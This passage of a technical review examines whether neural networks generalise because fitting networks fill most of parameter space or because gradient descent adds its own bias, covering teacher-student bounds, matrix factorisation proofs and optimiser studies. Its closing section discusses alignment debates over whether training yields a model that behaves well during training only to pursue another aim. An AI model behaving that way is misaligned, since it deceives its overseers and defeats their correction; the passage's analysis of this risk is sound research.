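Buzaglo and colleagues call the large network the student. They assume that a narrower network of the same depth, the teacher, labels every input correctly. A few of the student's units are enough to reproduce the teacher's outputs. If the other units have no effect on the student's output, their incoming weights can take any value.

For example, take a student with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no bias terms, and a teacher with only two hidden units. Suppose each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two of the student's hidden units need the teacher's 1,568 incoming and two outgoing weights, and the other 98 need outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 1,668 weights and leaves 76,832 free. The probability p that a random guess computes the teacher's function is therefore at least

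3^(−1,668) ≈ 10^(−796)

That is tiny, but a function that needed exact values for all 78,500 weights would have a probability of about 10^(−37,454). The difference matters because the amount of training data required depends on the logarithm of p. The researchers' bound on the error of guess and check guarantees an error below 5%, with 95% confidence, for about 37,000 training images. The classical bound for a finite class of functions, which counts every weight of the student, would require 1.7 million.

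The full theorem covers networks of any depth. If layer l has w_l units in the teacher and W_l in the student, and each weight can take Q values, then

ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ (w_l W_{l−1} + w_l)

where the sum runs over all layers and W₀ is the number of inputs. The theorem assumes that the training and test inputs come independently from the same distribution and that no label is wrong. Each weight and bias must be an independent, uniform draw from a finite set that includes zero. The activation must turn zero into zero, as ReLU does.

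The student's width appears in the formula because each copied unit has to ignore every extra unit in the layer below, which takes one zero weight per connection. The count is smaller if each unit also multiplies its weighted input by an adjustable number, much as the normalisation layers in many practical networks do. Setting this number and the bias to zero switches the unit off, and the weights leaving it no longer matter:

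ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σ (w_l w_{l−1} + 2W_l)

Copying a teacher with five units per layer fixes 505 of the 10,100 parameters between two 100-unit hidden layers in the plain network, and 225 of 10,200 in the network with scaling.

Buzaglo and colleagues also derive a version of the volume hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, networks with an error above ε make up less than a share δ of the volume of fitting networks, where

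δ = 2 exp(−(εn − ln(1/p)) / 6)

and n is the number of training examples. In the two-unit example, with 60,000 images and ε = 5%, δ is below 10^(−84). The result only becomes informative once εn is well above ln(1/p), which is about 1,830 here. With 16 images, εn is 0.8.

All this depends on how the parameters encode functions. Buzaglo and colleagues compare a network to a computer program written as a string of bits. A marker shows where the program ends, and the computer ignores any bits after it. A random 1,000-bit string has at least a 2^(−20) chance of giving the same function as any particular program that is 20 bits long, counting the marker. Short programs would lose this advantage if each valid program were listed once and one were picked from the list at random, even though the available functions would be the same.

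For real images, nobody knows how small a perfect teacher could be. No network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the accuracy of real networks on ImageNet. For a ResNet18 with 30% error, the teacher could have one-eighth of the channels in each layer and about 241,000 parameters. For a ResNet50 with 25% error, it could have one-twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 parameters. Networks this small can compute complicated functions, but there is no evidence that they can classify ImageNet without a single mistake, as the teacher must.

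### Continuous weights

With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher have zero volume, because each copied weight must equal one particular number. Buzaglo and colleagues solved this for two-layer networks by assuming that the training data lie at least a certain distance from the teacher's boundaries. But on Gaussian data, they found that this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for a finite set of weights.

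Madhow and Wang prove a result for ReLU networks of any depth, with each weight and bias uniform between −M and M. Instead of exact copies, they count near-copies, which they call deep lifts:

1. If the teacher has fewer layers than the student, add layers that pass its values on unchanged.
2. Let each copied weight vary within a short interval of length ρ next to the teacher's value.
3. Keep the weights from the inputs and copied units into the extra units within ρ′ of zero, and the biases of the extra units within 2ρ′ of −M. The extra units then receive negative totals, which ReLU turns into zero.
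4. Let every weight that leaves an extra unit take any value between −M and M.

Suppose step 2 applies to N parameters and step 3 to K. The near-copies then make up a share (ρ/2M)^N (ρ′/M)^K of the parameter space. A network with an error above t fits n random training examples with probability at most e^(−tn). Dividing the expected volume of bad fitting networks by the volume of near-copies gives

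P(error > t) ≤ (2M/ρ)^N (M/ρ′)^K e^(−tn)

Madhow and Wang mainly study regression, where a network fits if each output is within τ of its label. Its error is the share of new inputs on which it is off by more than τ, and the teacher must be within τ/2 everywhere. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, the error is then, with high probability, at most of order

wdWD / n

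apart from logarithms and a factor that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The part wWD comes from the number of parameters in steps 2 and 3. The extra d appears because small changes to the weights can grow exponentially as they pass through the teacher's layers. The interval ρ therefore has to shrink exponentially with d, and its logarithm enters the bound. If a particular teacher is more stable than this, the factor d can be much smaller.

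For w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 5, the product wdWD is 5,000. A student of this size with 784 inputs and two outputs has 119,100 parameters, almost 24 times as many. This comparison overstates the saving, because the order of magnitude, wdWD, leaves out the factor for the inputs. The next table, calculated from Madhow and Wang's formulas, gives the number of parameters that the near-copies restrict.

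| Inputs | Student width | All parameters | Restricted parameters | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 41,700 | 3,510 | 8% |
| 10 | 200 | 163,400 | 7,010 | 4% |
| 784 | 100 | 119,100 | 80,910 | 68% |
| 784 | 200 | 318,200 | 161,810 | 51% |

The network has 784 inputs, so switching off the 95 extra units in the first layer means keeping 74,480 incoming weights close to zero. Most of the reduction in constrained weights comes from the later layers, where the weights leaving those units can take any value.

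Even with the figure of 5,000, the guarantee rules nothing out at 16 images, because it limits the error rate to about 312 (5,000/16) and an error rate can't exceed 1. The exact inequality is much weaker. If the weights and pixels lie between −1 and 1 and τ is 1, it limits the error rate to about 823,000/n, which rules nothing out until the training set exceeds 823,000 images.

The guarantee also weakens as the student gets wider. Doubling W doubles the bound, so for any fixed number of images, it guarantees nothing once the student is wide enough. A bound based on the total parameter count would grow faster, because the number of weights between hidden layers quadruples when W doubles.

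### Training sets with wrong labels

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting wrong labels does only limited damage to a random network's answers on new inputs. The result applies to networks with binary inputs and weights, in which each unit outputs 1 if its total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

The proof builds a fitting network from two parts. One copies the teacher, and the other memorises which training labels are wrong. Two further layers reverse the teacher's answer wherever the memory part outputs 1. If noise flips a share q of the labels, the memory part needs roughly n × H(q) weights, where

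H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

At q = 10% this is about 0.47 weights per training example. The other weights in a large network can vary almost freely, so networks of this kind occupy enough volume to give a useful bound when n is large.

If the noise is independent of the inputs, the error of guess and check on new labels with the same noise approaches 2q(1 − q), which is 18% at q = 10%. Even a perfect classifier would disagree with 10% of those labels. To find the error e against the true labels, note that the network disagrees with a noisy label if exactly one of the two is wrong:

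e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = 2q(1 − q), so e = q

A network that fits training data with 10% of the labels wrong therefore gets about 10% of new inputs wrong. If the noise can depend on the inputs, the error measured against noisy labels is at most 1 − 2^(−H(q)), or about 28% when the noise rate q is 10%.

This result is precise, but it applies to very large networks and datasets. The networks need at least 16 layers, with widths that grow faster than n^(3/4). The number of examples must be much larger than d₀² log₂ d₀, where d₀ is the number of inputs. For images with 784 black-or-white pixels, that means many more than 5.9 million examples.

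Madhow and Wang allow ordinary ReLU networks and let an adversary choose which m labels to change. The part of the network that memorizes these labels gives each one its own narrow bump, with about m/D bumps per layer. The resulting error bound is of order W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed share q of the labels is wrong, this bound can't fall much below Wq. With W = 100 and 1% wrong labels, Wq is 1, so Harel and colleagues' result is much sharper where it applies.

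The same technique covers teachers that are sometimes wrong, which matters because no known network is perfect on MNIST. Madhow and Wang show that a teacher wrong on a share ε of inputs adds a term of order Wε to the error. For a student with 100 units per layer, even a teacher with 99.5% accuracy would add about 0.5.

They also consider sampling that favours low training loss, where the probability of choosing a fitting network is proportional to e^(−βL) and L is its average cross-entropy loss. In a task with s classes, the chance that the error exceeds their bound is then at most s^β times as large as when all fitting networks are equally likely. This theorem limits how much a preference for low loss can weaken the guarantee, but it doesn't show that the guarantee improves, even though lower normalised loss was associated with better accuracy among guessed LeNets. According to Madhow and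 Wang, Dziugaite and Roy (2025) apply the counting argument to this kind of sampling without requiring a perfect fit.

### A task where gradient descent is provably better

An upper bound on the error of guess and check can't show that gradient descent does better. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that gradient descent generalises better than guess and check for matrix factorisation, a simplified model that theorists often use in place of a neural network. To the researchers' knowledge, this is the first formal proof of such a gap.

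The task is to recover a hidden matrix T, a table of numbers, from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries:

y_i = Σ A_i[a, b] × T[a, b]

The weights A_i are known. Recovery is possible in principle because T has low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If T is a 2 by 2 matrix of rank one and the measurements show that three of its entries are 0.5, the fourth must also be 0.5. Without the rank condition, the fourth entry could be any number.

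The learner represents its answer Z as a product of d weight matrices, with an activation function between them if desired. Their inner dimension k is the width, and it is large enough for Z to have any rank. For two matrices U and V with no activation function, each entry of the answer is

Z[a, b] = Σ U[a, h] × V[h, b], summed over h = 1 to k

Guess and check draws U and V at random until the average squared error on the training measurements falls below a chosen threshold. The test then uses only measurements orthogonal to the training ones, so it measures error only on the parts of T that the training data leave undetermined.

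The width theorem states that, as k grows,

P(test loss < a | training loss < b) − P(test loss < a) → 0

for any fixed a and b above zero. Fitting the data therefore becomes no help, and guess and check does as well as a single random draw that ignores the measurements. The theorem requires weights drawn symmetrically around zero and scaled down by the square root of the width. The activation must be antisymmetric, as linear, tanh and sine functions are. For Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k.

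This follows from the formula for Z, in which each entry is a sum of k random products. As k grows, each entry approaches a Gaussian variable, and the entries, which are uncorrelated, become independent in the limit. In the 2 by 2 example, a guess that gets three entries right is then no more likely to get the fourth right, because the fourth is still a random number centred on zero. With a width of one, every guess would have rank one, so if three entries were correct, the fourth would have to be correct too.

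For gradient descent, the paper relies on an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues. The theorem covers products of two matrices with no activation function. It assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, a condition called restricted isometry. Random Gaussian measurements usually satisfy this condition if there are enough of them. Under these assumptions, gradient descent with small steps reaches a low test loss, and its chance of failing shrinks exponentially with width.

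However, this result requires extremely small starting weights. Their variance must be below a constant times k^(−13.5), which is 10^(−27) times the constant at a width of 100. As in the LeNet experiments, the optimiser's advantage depends on the scale of the starting weights.

The researchers also tested the prediction on 5 by 5 matrices of rank one, using 15 measurements and eight runs for each setting. In products of two matrices, the test loss of guess and check rose with width until it matched that of a random draw. Gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh activations, but less well with leaky ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Ordinary ReLU made so many entries zero that guess and check took too long to find a fit.

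### Depth has the opposite effect

The same paper proves that guess and check improves as the number of matrices d grows. Here T must have rank one and size one, there is no activation function, and the measurements must satisfy restricted isometry. The weights are Gaussian, and the learner rescales them so that their product also has size one. If the training loss is below a threshold b, the test loss is below a constant times b, except with probability of order 1/d.

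Multiplying many random matrices tends to stretch one direction far more than the others. If each matrix doubled the ratio between the largest and second-largest stretch, ten matrices would raise it to about 1,000. The product would then be almost rank one before the learner had seen any data. Under restricted isometry, two rank-one matrices that give nearly the same measurements must be close to each other, so a guess that fits must be close to T.

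In experiments with up to ten matrices of width five, the test loss of guess and check fell as depth increased and approached that of gradient descent. Buzaglo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different linear model, whose target had only one nonzero coefficient. Random sampling did little better with two or three layers than with one, but it did significantly better with more layers.

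### Why these theorems do not contradict each other

The theorems make different assumptions about the weights, the target and what counts as a fit.

| Result | Random weights | Target | What counts as a fit | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Uniform over a finite set that includes zero | A narrower network | Every label correct | Upper bound on error rises |
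| Madhow and Wang | Uniform between −M and M | A smaller network | Every output within τ | Upper bound on error rises |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, width | Symmetric, scaled down as width grows | A fixed low-rank matrix | Average squared error below a fixed threshold | Success falls to chance |
| The same paper, depth | Gaussian, with a product of size one | A rank-one matrix of size one | Average squared error below a fixed threshold | Success becomes nearly certain |

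The positive theorems keep the network fixed and show that the error bound goes to zero as the data increase. The width theorem instead lets the network grow while the data stay fixed. The positive bounds become vacuous in that case, so the failure does not contradict them. The existence of a small teacher does not explain the difference, because a factorisation of width one can compute any rank-one matrix, and so the target on which guess and check fails can also have a very small teacher.

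The width theorem also fixes the threshold on training loss before letting the width grow, so it does not rule out that, at each width, guess and check would generalise if the threshold were low enough. The paper rules this out only under more restrictive assumptions.

The weight distribution determines how likely a random network's extra units are to have no effect on its output. In Buzaglo and colleagues' setting, a weight is exactly zero with probability 1/Q at any width. In Madhow and Wang's, a strongly negative bias can make a ReLU unit output zero. The matrix model has no biases, and its linear or tanh units output zero only when their input is zero. Its weights shrink as the width grows, but there are more of them, so in a typical draw the many small contributions add up to Gaussian noise.

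The matrix test is also harder than ordinary image classification because it scores the learner only on what the measurements leave undetermined. In image classification, new images of a 7 share many inked pixels with the 7s in the training set. Even an infinitely wide random network tends to give similar images similar outputs, so fitting the training images provides information about new ones. In the paper's proof, each column of Z is a network's output for an input with a single nonzero entry. No two of these inputs overlap, so with an antisymmetric activation the wide network gets no information from similarity between them.

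### How the theorems compare with the experiments

None of the theorems predicts the measured effect of width. The positive bounds rise with width, but Peleg and Hein found that the accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, and Pakman and colleagues found a small improvement on MNIST. These results are consistent with the bounds, because an upper limit on error can rise while the error stays level, but the bounds don't explain the flat trend. The matrix theorem predicts an actual decline, which did not appear in LeNet. The overlap between images probably accounts for the difference. If a very wide network behaves like a Gaussian process that generalises, its accuracy should level off instead of falling to chance.

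For depth, the positive bounds again rise, and this time the measured accuracy of guess and check fell too. This agreement is weak evidence, since the bounds are far too loose to predict an error rate. In the matrix theorem, depth helps because it favours rank-one answers and the correct answer has rank one. Peleg and Hein's experiments showed the opposite trend, although Pakman and colleagues found that an extra layer sometimes helped. In a random ReLU network, depth can instead favour functions that give every image the same answer, and these cannot distinguish 0s from 7s. Whether more depth helps guess and check should therefore depend on whether it moves random networks towards the target or away from it.

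The theorems and experiments differ most on the probability that a random network succeeds. In the two-unit teacher example, the proof counts copies of the teacher that make up about 10^(−796) of all networks. Peleg and Hein fitted 128 images by guessing, which would have been impossible if the chance of fitting them were anywhere near that low. Getting 128 images right is easier than getting every image right, so the two probabilities need not match. But the size of the gap suggests that copies of a small teacher are a tiny part of the volume of fitting networks. To explain why guessed networks do well after fitting 16 or 128 images, a theorem would have to account for the rest of that volume, including the many networks that are mostly right without matching any perfect teacher.

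## Does the bias lie in the optimiser, the loss landscape or the architecture?

On the tasks tested so far, a network needs a suitable architecture to generalise at all, and gradient descent then makes it generalise better. The loss function plays no part in pure guess and check, but it affects where gradient descent ends up. Comparing test accuracies can't establish all of this, so the evidence also includes experiments that change the architecture or the optimiser.

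### What a match or a gap would imply

If guess and check had matched SGD, that would show that choosing by volume among networks that fit the training data is enough for good generalisation, but not that SGD succeeds because of volume, since two methods can reach the same accuracy for different reasons. On a linear task, for instance, the maximum-margin classifier and a typical separator might both score 95%. Gradient descent would still converge towards the maximum-margin classifier because of how the gradients shrink, whatever the volumes were. Testing whether SGD's results depend on volume requires changing the volumes and checking whether the results change with them.

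The gap that Peleg and Hein found shows that SGD adds something, but guess and check still did far better than chance, so the architecture contributes too. Mingard and colleagues argued in their 2023 preprint that SGD could be credited with the basic ability to generalise only if other optimisation methods found solutions that generalise significantly less well. Guess and check does so on small MNIST tasks, but this shows only that SGD contributes to high accuracy, not that it explains why networks generalise at all.

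### An architecture with no preference for simple functions

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, kept the optimiser out of the picture by studying random networks. They drew weights for networks with two inputs and one output, then evaluated each network on a 64 by 64 grid. This gives a small grey-scale picture of the function. They split the picture into waves and took the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

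C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|

Here f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. C is low for a picture that changes smoothly and high for one that looks like television static.

Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as depth and weight size increased. Shortcut connections between layers reduced complexity, and multiplying signals increased it. So the preference for simple functions comes from particular design choices and is not a general property of neural networks.

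To show what happens without this preference, Teney and colleagues built a network that favours no frequency over any other. Its hidden units are sine waves of fixed frequencies, and training adjusts only the strength and position of each wave. A version with one input and m grid points is easy to analyse:

f(x) = Σ [a_k cos(2πkx/m) + b_k sin(2πkx/m)], for k = 0 to m − 1

If the a's and b's are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal spread, the covariance between the outputs at points x and x′ is proportional to

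Σ cos(2πk(x − x′)/m)

This sum is m when the two points are the same and zero otherwise, because the waves cancel. Fitting the training points gives no information about any other point, so guess and check can do no better than chance on points outside the training set.

Gradient descent also fails here for the same reason. When it adjusts the a's and b's to correct the output at x, the output at x′ does not change, because the change is proportional to the same sum, which is zero. If the network had only the three slowest waves (k = 1 to 3) on a 64-point grid, the sum for neighbouring points would be 98% of its value for a single point. With either method, most of what the network learned at one point would then carry over to the next.

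Teney and colleagues trained their two-input version by gradient descent on 40% of the pixels in a photograph. It fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked essentially random. ReLU networks trained on the same pixels filled the gaps with smooth regions. Gradient descent therefore can't supply a useful bias on its own if the architecture doesn't connect one input with another.

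Teney and colleagues also report, in one sentence and without accuracies, that this architecture fails to reproduce the guess-and-check result of Chiang and colleagues. They call the original network an MLP, although Chiang and colleagues used LeNet in their main experiment. The photograph is better evidence, but it is an extreme case. It shows that some architectural preference is necessary, but not how much of SGD's accuracy on digits comes from LeNet's preference.

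### Is "loss landscape" the wrong name?

The title of the original paper, *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, credits the landscape. Teney and colleagues find this "slightly misleading", because in their view the important part is how the weights encode functions. One can see the distinction by writing the training loss in two parts:

L(θ) = ℓ(f_θ(x₁), …, f_θ(x_n))

The inner part, f_θ, is the parameter-function map, which depends on the architecture. The outer part, ℓ, is the loss function, which scores the outputs against the labels. Replacing logistic loss with squared error changes the height of the landscape everywhere, but not which parameter settings classify all the training images correctly.

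Teney and colleagues say of their replication that the original result still holds when squared error replaces cross-entropy. The result of pure guess and check cannot depend on this choice, because the method accepts or rejects a network by its answers and never calculates a loss. The switch is informative only for comparisons that also require a low loss, such as those within loss bins.

The title's claim isn't false, because the loss landscape includes the parameter-function map. The loss function also matters a great deal to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues' theorem depends on gradients that shrink exponentially as the margin grows, and the same shrinking stopped SGD early when it began from large weights. The loss function therefore helps explain what the optimiser adds, which the title was meant to dismiss.

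Teney and colleagues suggest an alternative title, *Uniformly Sampling the Weight Space Is All You Need*. In a footnote that compares weights to coordinates, they point out that "uniformly" involves an assumption. For example, there is no single correct way to pick a random point in a disc. If we draw the angle and the distance from the centre uniformly, half the points fall within half the radius of the centre. If we draw uniformly by area, only a quarter do.

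Whether good networks fill most of the volume depends partly on the distribution chosen for the weights. In practice, this choice seems to matter less than it might. Teney and colleagues got similar results with uniform, Gaussian and long-tailed weights, although they tested these only within the standard parameterisation. One reason to prefer the distribution used for initialisation is that gradient descent starts from it.

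### What happens when simple functions become less common?

The sine-wave network differs from an ordinary one in several ways. Mingard, Rees and colleagues made a smaller change when they raised the spread of the random weights in ten-layer tanh networks from 1 to 8. Networks trained with SGD then became more complex and less accurate on simple targets. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the version of their paper published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, explains why a fairly modest change in the bias can reduce accuracy so much.

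The main test used seven binary inputs. Each network had 40 units per layer and trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, with 1,000 runs for each target function. At a spread of 8, random networks were still strongly biased towards simple functions, and the simplest were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. However, the average probability across all 2¹²⁸ functions is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. At a spread of 1, the probabilities nearly followed the formula for small ReLU networks, which gives the most common function a probability of about 1%.

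A preference this strong can still be too weak because complex functions are so numerous. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Measurements at a spread of 1 came close to this. If α were 0.9, functions of complexity 150 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 50, even though each simple function would still be far more likely than each complex one.

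The trained networks differed just as sharply. Among 10,000 samples in a test with 100 training inputs, every solution from networks with a spread of 8 had a complexity of about 70 or more, while every solution from networks with a spread of 1 had a complexity of about 70 or less.

They saw the same trend on images, using networks with 200 units per layer and training sets of 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error rose as they increased the spread of the weights or the number of layers. They plot these errors but don't state the values. On very complex targets, every version of the network did badly, so the usual bias towards simple functions gave little advantage.

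This is the kind of intervention needed to test whether SGD depends on volume, but the larger starting weights may also have weakened SGD's own bias. A second result helps to separate the two effects. The researchers predicted the complexity of SGD's solutions without using SGD:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

P(K) comes from random networks, m is the number of training examples, and ε is a function's error rate. The average covers only the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity, since less accurate ones would rarely fit the training data. The prediction followed the main trends at both spreads and for several training set sizes. If damage to the optimiser were the main cause, we would have no reason to expect the SGD results to track random sampling this well. But the comparison only concerns complexity, and equally complex functions can differ greatly in accuracy,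 so SGD could still have added substantial bias of its own.

### Is the volume hypothesis circular?

Supporters of the volume hypothesis argue that networks generalise because most networks that fit the training data do. Pakman and colleagues object that this explains little, since whether a network generalises well depends on data outside the training set, not just on its weights and the training set. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. They would start from simplicity bias, which can be defined without mentioning a target, and treat the large volume of networks that generalise well as a consequence of it.

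Teney and colleagues added a band of uniform grey to each MNIST digit and trained networks on images where both the digit and the shade predicted the correct output. In one test set only the shade predicted the output, and in another only the digit did. A network that has learned the shade generalises well on the first test set and badly on the second, even though its weights and the volume around them are the same in both cases.

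An architecture that generalises well on one task can also generalise poorly on another. In another of their experiments, the label depended on the remainder when a sum of integers was divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only with 10. Some networks with other activations, tuned to have a bias towards more complex functions, learned all three.

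The best reply is to state the hypothesis without mentioning test data. Calculating P(S), the share of parameter space that fits the training set, requires only the training labels. Each added image multiplies P(S) by the chance that a network fitting the earlier images also gets the new one right, so the nth root of P(S) for n images is a geometric mean of accuracy on new images. Researchers can calculate this mean before looking at any test images, then use those images to test whether it is correct.

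In this form the hypothesis is well defined, and it isn't a tautology because it fails for some architectures. The sine-wave network would fit n two-class images about once in 2ⁿ guesses, an average of 50% per image. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* similarly uses P(S) to measure how well a network's bias matches the data.

The reply doesn't explain why P(S) is so high for handwritten digits. An explanation needs both an account of which functions the architecture favours and the fact that digit labels resemble those functions. Pakman and colleagues are right that volume can't be the starting point. But an explanation based on simplicity bias also depends on the target, because a preference for simple functions leads to good generalisation only where the correct function is simple in the relevant sense. Mingard and colleagues tested networks on the parity function, whose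 output depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even. With five inputs and 16 of the 32 cases used for training, the networks did worse than random guessing.

### Is it the noise, the gradients or the choice of optimiser?

The best evidence for optimiser bias on small MNIST tasks is still Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD improved almost every network found by guess and check. The finding doesn't show which feature of SGD is responsible. For years the leading candidate was the noise from using small batches of images, because in early experiments small batches improved generalisation by up to 5% over large ones.

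*Stochastic training is not necessary for generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) challenged the view that generalisation depends on the noise in SGD. As Pakman and colleagues summarise it, gradient descent on the whole training set, with explicit regularisation, performed comparably to SGD. Three of the researchers also worked on the guess-and-check paper, and people sometimes cite the two results together as evidence against optimiser bias. But Geiping and colleagues' method still followed gradients, so their result is not evidence against a bias that comes from the gradients themselves. The added regularisation may also have replaced the effect of the noise, so the noise could still be useful in SGD even if it isn't necessary.

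Full-batch gradient descent has a bias of its own even before anyone adds a regulariser. If it took infinitely small steps, it would follow the slope of L exactly. With steps of size η, it instead stays close to the path of steepest descent on a slightly different loss:

L + (η/4) ‖∇L‖²

To see where the extra term comes from, let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L. Following the slope continuously for a time η moves the parameters by −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, plus smaller terms, whereas a gradient descent step moves them by only −η∇L. The extra term has gradient (η/2)H∇L, so adding it to L cancels the (η²/2)H∇L part of the continuous movement. Gradient descent therefore tends to avoid steep regions, and larger steps strengthen the effect. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Barrett and Dherin on this kind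 of implicit regularisation and notes that the full-batch and small-batch versions differ.

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they find. In one demonstration, they trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels scrambled in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. In each of ten trials, all three optimisers started from the same weights.

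Networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three tasks at the end of training. The researchers stopped training on each task according to test error, so they attribute the advantage to Shampoo forgetting less of the earlier tasks. The Shampoo networks also represented the images in fewer independent directions. In a second test, networks learned two digits at a time, with one pass through the data for each pair. Networks trained with Adam were accurate only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

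*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with a variant of L-BFGS, a method that uses past gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. With early stopping, the two had similar test performance but found qualitatively different solutions. Without early stopping, L-BFGS could reach a much lower training loss than SGD, but the resulting networks overfitted. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee good test performance, even though guessed LeNets with lower normalised loss did better.

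Neither study compares optimisers at strictly equal training loss. Pascanu and colleagues chose the stopping point by test error, and the L-BFGS comparison matched test performance. Both studies support the claim that the optimiser affects which solution a network reaches, but some of the difference between solutions could come from how far each method had lowered the loss. Peleg and Hein's comparison after a single pass of SGD comes closest to an equal-loss test on small MNIST, and there SGD still beat guess and check within the same loss bins.

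Pascanu and colleagues also raise a difficulty for anyone who wants to divide the credit between optimiser and architecture. A change to one can look exactly like a change to the other. Take a positive weight w and write it as φ², so that training adjusts φ. A small gradient step on φ changes w by about

Δw = −4η w × (∂L/∂w)

An optimiser that multiplies each weight's step by 4w would follow the same path without any change to the network. Either way, weights near zero barely move, which favours networks with many negligible weights. This bias can therefore be attributed to a change in the architecture or a change in the optimiser, depending on which description is used.

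Guess and check doesn't settle which description is right. If φ is uniform between −1 and 1, and w takes the same sign as φ, then 10% of the weights are smaller than 0.01 in size. If w itself is uniform, only 1% are. In the first case, part of the preference for small weights counts as architectural, while in the second all of it counts as the optimiser's. Peleg and Hein's gap of 13.5 points is well defined because both methods used the same network and starting distribution, but its size as a measure of optimiser bias depends on those choices.

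### Can volume predict what training will produce?

Researchers concerned that AI systems could acquire harmful aims have debated these results on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. If training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume, one could predict how likely a behaviour is by estimating how much of parameter space produces it. The researchers disagree about whether training is likely to produce a model that behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other aim. Some argued that it is, because a great many aims would lead to this behaviour. Critics answered that the same counting would wrongly predict that networks always overfit, because functions that fit the training data but generalise badly vastly outnumber those that generalise well. Measuring volume instead of counting functions avoids that mistake, so the guess-and-check results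 matter to the debate.

The failed replication weakens the case for using volume to predict what training will produce. On 0s and 7s, SGD regularly produces networks that random sampling rarely finds, so the typical network that fits the data is a poor guide to the trained one. Suppose two behaviours fit the training data equally well, but one takes up 99% of the fitting volume and the other 1%. If the optimiser favours the rarer behaviour by a factor of 1,000, training will produce it about 91% of the time. If the volumes differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, as they sometimes do in estimates for individual functions, the same factor makes no practical difference. A prediction from volume is therefore only as reliable as our knowledge of how strongly the optimiser can favour one behaviour over another, and nobody has measured that for the behaviours in dispute.

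This weakens both the argument that a harmful behaviour is likely because it fills a lot of parameter space and the reassurance that one is unlikely because it fills very little. Gradient descent can find functions that fill very little of the space when the data require them. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce a detailed photograph and then shuffled the weights within each layer. The functions became simple again, so the detail had depended on precise weights that random sampling would be very unlikely to hit.

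The behaviours in dispute would also have to agree on the training data and differ later, in situations unlike it. Test accuracy on more MNIST digits provides little evidence about such cases. When SGD was compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which closely approximates random sampling at low loss, the two gave similar answers on ordinary photographs but differed more on damaged ones. Even a perfect match on small MNIST tasks would not have tested predictions about behaviour in unfamiliar situations.
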